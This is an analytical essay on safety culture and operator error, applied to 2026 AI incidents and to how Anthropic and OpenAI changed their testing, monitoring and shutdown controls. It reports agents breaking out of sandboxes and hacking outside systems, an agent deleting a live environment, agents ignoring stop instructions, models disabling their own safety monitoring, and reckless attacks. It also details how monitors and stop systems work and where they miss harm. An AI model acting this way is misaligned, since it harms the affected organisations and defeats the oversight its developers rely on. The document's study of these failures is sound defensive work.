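Safeguards delay changes, even when a faster change would be safer. If every change to a chatbot is limited to 1% of traffic for three days, a fix for dangerous behaviour would leave 99% of users with the old version during that time. Companies therefore need a faster route for urgent fixes. But staff will be tempted to call ordinary changes urgent, and urgent fixes can also contain defects. The faster route could still include a short first stage and an automatic rollback.

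Safeguards make a system more complex. Microsoft moved traffic between gateways and had working servers take over from failed ones to keep its services available. Both measures normally help, but in November they added to the overload. Removing the hazard avoids this complexity. For example, if an agent never receives a password for the live database, the organisation doesn't need to monitor how the agent uses it.

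People may also take greater risks because they trust a safeguard. Anthropic, for instance, relied largely on the sandbox when it tested models without their usual protections. A company can guard against this by periodically assuming that its main safeguard has failed and asking what would limit the damage. If nothing would, the company needs a second barrier that the same error could not disable, such as a separate block on outgoing traffic controlled by another team.

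No design can anticipate every legitimate need, so operators will sometimes have to get past a safeguard. Without an official way to do so, they will find an unofficial one, like the bar codes on the doorframes. An emergency override can require the operator to give a reason, alert a second person at once and expire after an hour. Designers would learn from frequent overrides which safeguard does not fit the work.

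## What is a safety culture, and what does blame do to it?

Designers can learn from a workaround only if somebody tells them about it. A nurse who scans a spare bar code on a doorframe is unlikely to mention it if she expects a reprimand. Whether she expects one depends on the hospital's safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that shape how an organisation treats risk in daily work.

### A term from the Chernobyl inquiries

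On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. In a report on the accident later that year, a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term "safety culture", which it later defined as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

The 1986 report relied on Soviet accounts and mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules. In 1992 the group revised its view, giving more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It also found that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule in force at the time. According to Kroll and colleagues, managers delayed the test for many hours, into the night, so that the plant could keep supplying factories that had production quotas to meet. The late shift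 did not recognise the dangerous condition this created.

Safety culture has many definitions. The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London described it as the way people typically do things in an organisation. By that definition every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad, and an investigator can find a bad one after any accident. That diagnosis is useful only if the investigator identifies particular habits that somebody could change.

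### Reason's five components

James Reason divided safety culture into five parts. In an informed culture, the people who run a system know its current weaknesses. That knowledge depends on a reporting culture, in which staff disclose their errors and near misses. Staff will do that only in a just culture, where they trust that an honest report won't be used against them. A flexible culture lets decisions pass to whoever knows most about a problem, as happens on aircraft carriers. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from what it hears and makes the necessary changes.

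An organisation can have some of these parts without the others. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders promptly reported a software flaw to its manufacturer, but the leaders responsible for incident response were poorly informed about the agents' message board.

### Honest error, risky habit and recklessness

A just culture needs a way to decide which conduct deserves punishment. In 2001 David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, proposed a scheme that many hospitals now use. It separates human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Human error is unintended, and managers should support the person and correct the conditions that led to it. At-risk behaviour is taking a shortcut without seeing the risk, or believing the risk is justified, often because everyone else takes the shortcut too. Managers should coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut. Reckless behaviour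 is consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk, and it warrants discipline.

Suppose three engineers each start a test in a sandbox that is connected to the internet. Ana misread a menu and believes she closed the connection. Ben skipped the connection check because his team always skips it before a deadline. Carla ran the check and saw it fail, but started the test anyway so she could go home. The three sandboxes are equally dangerous. Punishment might deter Carla, but Ana did not choose her error, and Ben's colleagues would keep skipping the check if the deadlines stayed the same.

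The category should not depend on the outcome. If the company disciplines only engineers whose tests cause damage, Carla may not even get a warning while Ana loses her job through bad luck.

Reason suggested asking whether an equally qualified colleague would have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, there is little point in blaming the individual. This test excuses Ben because his whole team skips the check, but the company should then ask why his manager allowed that. The manager who set the deadline is also a poor judge of Ben's case. Sidney Dekker has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it lies.

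A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The employees called this a pretext and said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

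A just culture does not protect people who knowingly leak secrets, so the dismissals could be compatible with one if OpenAI is right. If the employees are right, the company punished the openness that a safety culture depends on. Public information doesn't show who is right. But the employees warned that their former colleagues had become more cautious about speaking up. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because someone who can't tell which conversation with an outside researcher broke the rules may avoid all such conversations.

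Ridicule can discourage reports too. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, admitted in a post that an agent she was testing had nearly emptied her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Futurism calls the post "widely mocked". Other engineers with similar stories may have kept them private.

### Why better teams can report more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, joined a study of medication errors in two hospitals. She surveyed the staff of eight units about their leadership and working relationships, expecting the better-led units to make fewer errors. To find errors, investigators visited the units every few days for six months, read patients' charts and talked with staff. The highest rate of detected errors was about ten times the lowest, and Edmondson reported in 1996 that the better-led units had higher rates.

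She suspected that people in these units were more willing to discuss their errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, interviewed and observed the staff, then ranked the units by how open they seemed. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In the less open units, nurses described managers who blamed people for mistakes.

Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had made. Some of the better-led units may actually have made more errors, for instance because their patients needed more medicines. The study is still a good reason to distrust a simple count of known errors, which depends on both how many errors people make and how many they reveal.

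US aviation shows how an organisation can get more reports. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain some weeks earlier. They told their company, which warned its pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

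The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The programme has since received well over a million reports.

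Flying has become much safer since 1976, but nobody can say how many accidents these reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a hazard is, because the protection from penalties gives some pilots an extra reason to send them. The programme's clearest success is that large numbers of people who feared punishment now describe their errors.

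A rise in reports can therefore be good news. Suppose an AI company has 200 near misses in one quarter and staff report 10% of them, or 20. The company then promises not to punish honest errors and shortens the reporting form. The next quarter has 150 near misses and staff report 40%, or 60. Reports have tripled although near misses have fallen by 25%.

The same rise could also mean that the tests had become more dangerous. To find out, the company needs a count of incidents that does not depend on willingness to report. It could search its network logs for unexpected connections and check what share of them staff had already reported. If that share rises from 10% to 40%, staff have become more willing to report. Outsiders comparing companies face the same problem, because a developer that discloses 80 losses of control, as OpenAI reportedly did to the California attorney general's office,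 may look worse than one that never counted its own.

### What surveys can show

Researchers usually study safety culture by measuring safety climate, employees' shared view at a particular time of how seriously their organisation takes safety. A questionnaire might ask whether managers would delay a job to deal with a hazard. Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have compared the answers with accident records.

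In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues compared several influences on workplace safety and found that a group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Sharon Clarke had found in 2006 that people in a better climate followed safety rules more closely and were more likely to volunteer for safety activities, but that the link to accidents was weak.

Injuries can also affect safety climate, because people who have just seen a colleague injured may rate their managers lower. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Employees' perception of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more consistently than any other part of climate they examined.

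Most of this evidence concerns injuries to workers, which are common enough to measure. Major accidents may have different causes. British studies of hazardous industrial sites found no significant correlation between injuries that kept people off work and leaks of dangerous substances. A company can prevent falls by getting staff to hold the handrail without making its pipes any less likely to leak. Similarly, an AI developer should be careful about assuming that good survey results mean fewer sandbox escapes.

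Surveys are more useful for finding disagreements inside an organisation. If 90% of managers but only 40% of on-call engineers say that anyone may stop a test, the company has found a problem it can fix, whether or not its overall score predicts accidents.

### Permission to object is not enough

A dangerous test may continue even if every engineer says that anyone may stop it. Kroll and colleagues follow the sociologist Susan Silbey in warning engineers against treating culture like an operating system that a company can install. Culture determines which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. For example, culture can allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on the organisation having agreed beforehand to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Otherwise, staff have to win the same argument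 each time, often against a deadline.

Their examples include Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. The bank's risk department had tested its investments and found them vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, then changed core assumptions in its risk model. The bank did not reduce the risk enough, and about two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed it.

Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of appointing official critics. In experiments, a person assigned to argue against a group has limited effect if the others see the dissent as a formality. A reviewer who challenges reassuring test results at an AI company would therefore need independence, access to the evidence, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision.

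They offer site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large internet services running, as a better model. Its main tool is an error budget, a limit on failure that managers accept in advance. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of downtime. Once outages use up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a postmortem.

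Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this discipline accepts a certain amount of failure, whereas safety engineering tries to avoid defined losses altogether. A developer could still adopt the practice of committing in advance, but set the budget for failures at zero. One unexplained connection from a sandbox would then stop all tests of that kind until a named executive had approved a written explanation. Under that rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would still have had to recognise such a connection on 27 June, but they would not have had to argue for a pause.

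Kroll and colleagues argue mostly from cases they chose because a disaster had occurred, so their argument cannot show how often advance commitments prevent disasters. But it does explain why an organisation can encourage people to speak up and still ignore them.

### User error at Amazon and Meta

Companies also have to decide what an incident was before they can learn from it. Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about a December 2025 outage in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted a live environment. In February 2026 the newspaper cited employees who said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and it reported a second outage involving an AI tool.

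Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in configuring access controls, not AI. It said any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company called the report of a second event "entirely false". Futurism still reports at least two outages, and says Amazon's leaders acknowledged in March that changes made with AI's help were disrupting Amazon's retail business.

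The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they sound. An engineer with the same excessive access could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but few engineers would delete a live system to fix a bug. The excessive access made the deletion possible, the agent chose it, and people had left the agent to work alone. Amazon's remedies also addressed more than the user's error, since they included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would protect against both careless engineers and unpredictable agents.

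Meta gave a similar explanation for a data exposure in March 2026. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to Futurism, which draws on The Information and The Verge, the agent posted a wrong answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

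A spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question. The employee, the spokesperson said, knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot, and would have avoided the problem with better knowledge or "other checks". That is probably true, but the exposure would also have been avoided if the agent had waited for approval, if its answer had been right, or if one employee could not have opened the data alone.

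The footer was also a weak safeguard, like the permanent "Verify" message in Skitka's experiment. In its explanation, Meta treated the employee's trust in the answer as a personal failing, but automation bias is common enough that a company should design for it.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic first described the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests as closer to operational failures than to failures of its models. It relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

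The company changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted the recorded runs from various points and altered the evidence the models received. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when they strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead with the attack much less often. The operators could have supplied that information from the start, but none of the original prompts specified which systems were in scope.

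Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of a misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The operators' error was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

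The cause an investigator identifies therefore depends on what they compare the incident with. The open connection explains the harm if they compare it with a properly sealed environment, but the model's recklessness explains much of it if they compare it with a more cautious model in the same environment. Anthropic is uncertain how well its simulations predict real behaviour, so the percentages are less reliable than the finding that both factors mattered.

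### Was OpenAI's incident a human failure?

The argument over OpenAI's incident began within days of its disclosure. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives the views of several security specialists. Martin Boone said the incident looked like human error and that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams called it an enormous failure of control. Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026) reports that many observers thought OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" to try to shift blame from its executives and engineers to its AI.

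In September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a report that called the incident chiefly a human failure, according to Bolt's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall. On this view, the attack resulted from what people had built and allowed, not from agents going rogue.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in detail for the same conclusion in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They say that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and limits. They count 64 days from the first sighting of forbidden internet access, on 26 May, to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of a research model still running. The company also deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work. The authors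 warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may end up making the company's defence for it.

Mowshowitz had already criticised OpenAI from the opposite side in August, for treating its problem as "mostly prosaic". If agents cooperate without permission and look for new ways out, closing each opening will not be enough. His post came before the Bulletin's report, but it states the main objection to it.

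Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI's managers made the important decisions, including the one to resume tests on 7 July. They go too far in saying there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI could switch the agents off, but its July repair did not contain them while the tests continued. Some of OpenAI's training had also rewarded the agents' behaviour, so a failure of the model can result from an earlier operator error.

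### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. In a passage that Kroll and colleagues quote, she argues that the causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, for which no certification existed. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its own certification, so only the pilots could be said to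 have failed.

Kroll and colleagues put the Uber crash in Tempe in the same category. Prosecutors charged the test driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, although the company's software had also failed to recognise the victim. Early factory owners similarly blamed injuries on careless workers, until engineers began building forcing functions into the machines. Kroll and colleagues expect the pattern to recur in medicine, where a nurse may be blamed for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice.

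The employee who followed the agent's answer at Meta fits the description fairly well. The engineer behind a misconfigured role at Amazon may not, because an engineer can choose what access to grant. The concept works best for people who had responsibility but lacked the time, information or authority to act on it. It becomes an excuse if people apply it to everyone who worked with an automated system.

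The opposite worry is that nobody remains accountable once investigators blame the system. Hundreds of people contribute to an AI model, and each can truthfully say the decision was somebody else's. Kroll and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. They add that an organisation can avoid responsibility by treating failures as inevitable. Blaming the model also leaves nobody accountable, because nobody can fine or dismiss it.

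In medicine, the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued for a middle course in 2009, saying that hospitals had applied "no blame" too broadly. They wrote that a doctor who persistently fails to clean his hands should face a penalty if the hospital has installed enough dispensers and trained its staff. The hospital has to make the safe action practical before it punishes people for omitting it.

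Executives need the same rule, since they can change more of the conditions than an on-call engineer can. A company could record who accepted each major risk, what that person knew and what would make them reconsider. After an incident, it could use that record to judge the decision without relying on hindsight or blaming the last person who touched the system.

### What each explanation leads an organisation to fix

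The choice of explanation has practical consequences, because people tend to repair only what they regard as the cause.

| Explanation | Likely fixes | What they may leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| One person's error | Training, reminders, discipline | The access that made the error harmful |
| A badly designed system | Narrower permissions, isolation, independent checks | A model that acts recklessly when a barrier fails |
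| The model's behaviour | New training, tests before release, monitoring | Open connections and excessive access |
| Management's decisions | More time and staff, authority to stop, accountable executives | Technical faults that nobody has noticed |

A company should usually start with a fix that would help under more than one explanation of what went wrong. Narrower access would have limited the damage at Amazon whether the engineer or the agent was more at fault, and the company could introduce it before settling which. Changing a model takes longer, and its developer may not know whether the change works outside a simulation.

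But access controls can also fail, so Anthropic's second investigation was worthwhile. Under the July explanation, the main remedy was better isolation. After revising that explanation, the company added tests for reckless behaviour to its pre-release checks, including a misconfigured exercise that a model can't solve without leaving the permitted systems. If its staff had been content to call the incidents operational failures, they would have had little reason to build that test.

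## How do AI developers handle operator error now?

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI changed how they test, monitor and stop their models, and published many of the changes between August and November. Some of the measures are in force, while others were still plans when the companies described them. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI developers have been the main source of information about their technology's risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

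### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, then resumed them under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to the rules, and says it also follows them in its own tests.

By default, a test must run in a sandbox with no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. This check would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environments. Testers should also have the model look for a way out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds one.

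Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for other ways to complete it. OpenAI's investigation offers some support for this rule. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 tasks, only 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. However, some of them may be solvable but very hard, and hard tasks also keep agents working longer, which gives them more time to explore. The rule is difficult to apply to a test meant to find the limit of a model's abilities, unless the tester builds each task around a known solution.

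The prompt has to list the permitted targets and actions. It should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. In Anthropic's tests, the false claim gave models a reason to treat the real internet as part of a simulation. An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open, but models can disobey instructions, as Replit's agent did.

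OpenAI has some evidence that instructions help. When its models attempted ExploitGym with the system prompt and supporting software of a released product, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a check for an open connection would not have helped. Safety in such a test depends on clear limits and on a monitor that ends the run when the model exceeds them. Anthropic's rules call for such a monitor, but for tests that need the internet, the company has so far promised only to work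 out with testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

The August post does not explain how Anthropic checks that testers follow the rules. The rules also add work to every evaluation, and Irregular typically had two or three days for thousands of simulations. If the deadlines stay the same, testers will be under pressure to skip the checks the rules require.

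### Training environments and access

Anthropic required every training environment that staff repaired during the April freeze to pass a new review before it was used in another training run. Environments must now follow a common specification, and the company has added technical safeguards against exposing a model's reasoning to the graders. After the July incidents, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some of the higher-risk environments still needed human review, and the company was still tightening the criteria for reviewers to dismiss a flag.

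Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access (permission that continues between tasks) to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This limits the harm from a lapse, because staff have fewer permissions to remember to withdraw. In August the company was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Of all its measures, these controls address operator error most directly.

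In its plan of 26 August, OpenAI assumes that any single barrier may fail. High-risk work has to run in virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox and another surrounds the wider group of machines, so one wrong setting should not open a route to the internet. OpenAI does not say in its report whether different teams configure the two layers.

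In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company's most advanced models should train without live internet access. A model must pass a safety review before employees may use it for practical work, and another before release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems, which could reveal a faulty setting that the staff who configured the system had missed.

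### Monitoring

Anthropic now monitors its high-risk tests with a classifier, a program that sorts events into categories. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The block therefore does not depend on how quickly or carefully that person reads the alert. A similar classifier covers the higher-risk training environments. For most other internal agent work, software reviews the records afterwards.

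OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said that by late October it was monitoring every training run and test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with most work by somewhat weaker models. The first layer of monitoring uses little computing power. It checks a model's internal activity for worrying patterns and is set to allow many false alarms. Other AI models then examine the flagged cases more closely before the system alerts a person, which should reduce the number of false alarms people see. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the monitoring adds 20% to the computing OpenAI uses during development.

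OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer did not flag. In the earlier example, one harmful action was hidden among about 9,791 unflagged ones. A 5% sample would contain about 490 of these, with only a one in twenty chance of including the harmful one. Over many weeks, however, the samples would show roughly how much the first layer misses, which its alerts cannot show.

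### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this rule without mentioning that it applies only to the most severe alerts.

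In June, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to argue for stopping the test. Under the new rule, anyone who wants such a test to continue has to show that the alert is false.

If the notification and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for about an hour. That delay would have been acceptable in July, since OpenAI's replay of the events produced an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in. It would have been too long in Anthropic's package incident, in which 15 real systems ran the malicious package within an hour, and far too long for the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds. Preventing harm that happens this quickly requires blocking the action automatically and having a person review it afterwards.

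False alarms could weaken the rule. A responder who needs ten minutes per alert can dismiss only three in half an hour, so if four arrive together, she has to pause at least one test. If these pauses are usually unnecessary, the teams may start to classify fewer alerts as most severe. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends largely on how OpenAI defines that category, and in August it was still developing the definitions.

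### Stopping and restarting work

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identification number, and the system checks whether the job is still authorised whenever a model needs to produce output. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the model can no longer produce output for that job. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. It is also separate from the code that research teams write and frequently change, so an error in one team's code should not disable it.

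The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitoring system gives the order to stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training work stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In August, OpenAI had described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems only as a goal, and it was still working on a way to end a test when nobody answers a page.

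OpenAI also promised in August to clarify who may pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart, but it does not name these people in its plan. The authority to restart matters at least as much as the authority to stop, because the break-in followed a restart.

### The September escape

On Sunday, 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new measures, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today.

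OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports.

Detection had improved greatly since July, when agents had been reaching the internet for more than 11 days before an alert led staff to the break-in. But prevention had failed again, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan for layered isolation. The cause was again a wrong setting in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Business Today reported that the training run was still under way when the investigation began, but not how long the model kept its access, so it is unclear how quickly staff decided to stop.

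The September case is better evidence for monitoring than both companies' published replays of earlier incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its earlier incidents, and OpenAI had a similar result with the Hugging Face break-in. But Anthropic built its monitors after those incidents, and OpenAI improved its own using lessons from the break-in, so the monitors should do well on those cases. In September they caught a new one, although the timings still come from OpenAI.

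TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı* reports that in two incidents in early October, OpenAI models working on software disabled safety monitoring or its alerts, in one case after misinterpreting a user's instruction to send no messages. OpenAI did not put either incident in its highest priority category, and nothing stopped the models automatically. The 30-minute rule therefore probably did not apply.

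The loss of monitoring deserves a fast response even when no other harm has occurred, because staff may not notice a break-in if the monitoring is switched off. A company may still want to reserve its highest category for events such as break-ins. OpenAI has since updated its controls and is working on a system to ensure that all work meets its monitoring requirements.

OpenAI says it paused its most capable models without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. It now proposes common standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any incident. Both companies could evidently tolerate delays of weeks, but this doesn't show much about whether either would accept a delay of six months.

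### Telling those affected

Developers can warn affected organisations only after noticing an incident themselves. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so it could not have told the affected organisations for about seven months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that the admissions following OpenAI's disclosure included the hacking of an Australian government website.

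Faster detection shortens this delay only if somebody is responsible for contacting the victims. OpenAI's August plan lists notification among the decisions for which it still had to clarify who was responsible. A workable rule would start the deadline for notifying victims when the company first has good reason to suspect harm outside the company. If staff wait until they understand the whole incident, the affected organisation loses time it could use to change passwords and look for damage.

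### Learning from incidents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting serious incidents. One team saw forbidden internet access that month, but this did not lead to an early response. Perhaps the team did not think it was serious enough for the formal process. If so, the process needed clearer examples of what to report, including strange behaviour that has not yet done any harm.

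In September OpenAI introduced another process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and publish cases of misalignment, and came with six reports on the previous six months. Publication is voluntary. Anthropic has also promised to report regularly on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it includes.

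Both companies have also reviewed old records. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on. A company could look for such a trend during training instead of afterwards.

OpenAI promised in August to keep reviewing how its staff had responded to the early warnings. By early December it had announced many new procedures but does not appear to have published the review's findings. Mowshowitz's August objection that OpenAI's report gave none of its employees' reasoning therefore still applies. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot judge whether the 30-minute rule addresses the reason the June test continued.

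Amazon has a longer-established method, called Correction of Error. The team responsible for a fault writes down what happened, when staff noticed it and how customers were affected. The team keeps asking why until it reaches causes the company can change, then gives each remedy an owner and a deadline. The process is supposed to avoid assigning blame, which fits poorly with Amazon publicly attributing the Kiro outage to "user error", although the company's remedies did include changes to the system. Amazon keeps most of these documents private, so outsiders cannot tell how well the process works.

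Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have published a comparable deadline for dealing with an alert, or a rule on who may restart a test, though they may have such rules internally. In May 2025, after the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, Grok echoed extremist posts for about 16 hours. Either the monitoring had not started or it did not lead to a quick response.

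### Outside investigators

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Its terms are broader than those METR had in the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI asked it to examine only a week of events. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published findings from the Anthropic investigation.

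METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic, which are easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the company's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from its internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

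METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much more access, but examined how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others speed up too.

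The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year. This pace matters for operator error because, if development keeps accelerating, the staff who review training environments will fall behind again, as they did in spring 2026, unless their capacity grows too.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Their access can include source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. They have not yet published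 their reports. Most of the work concerns models and safeguards, and none of the announced work examines how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings of May and June.

Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR accepts no payment, but developers have given it free use of their models. This need not bias its conclusions, but a developer can choose not to invite an evaluator back. Evaluators make errors too, though in August an initial scan by METR of its own tests found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone (METR, 2026).

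### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. A provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and stop the system. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform the provider and the authorities of serious incidents.

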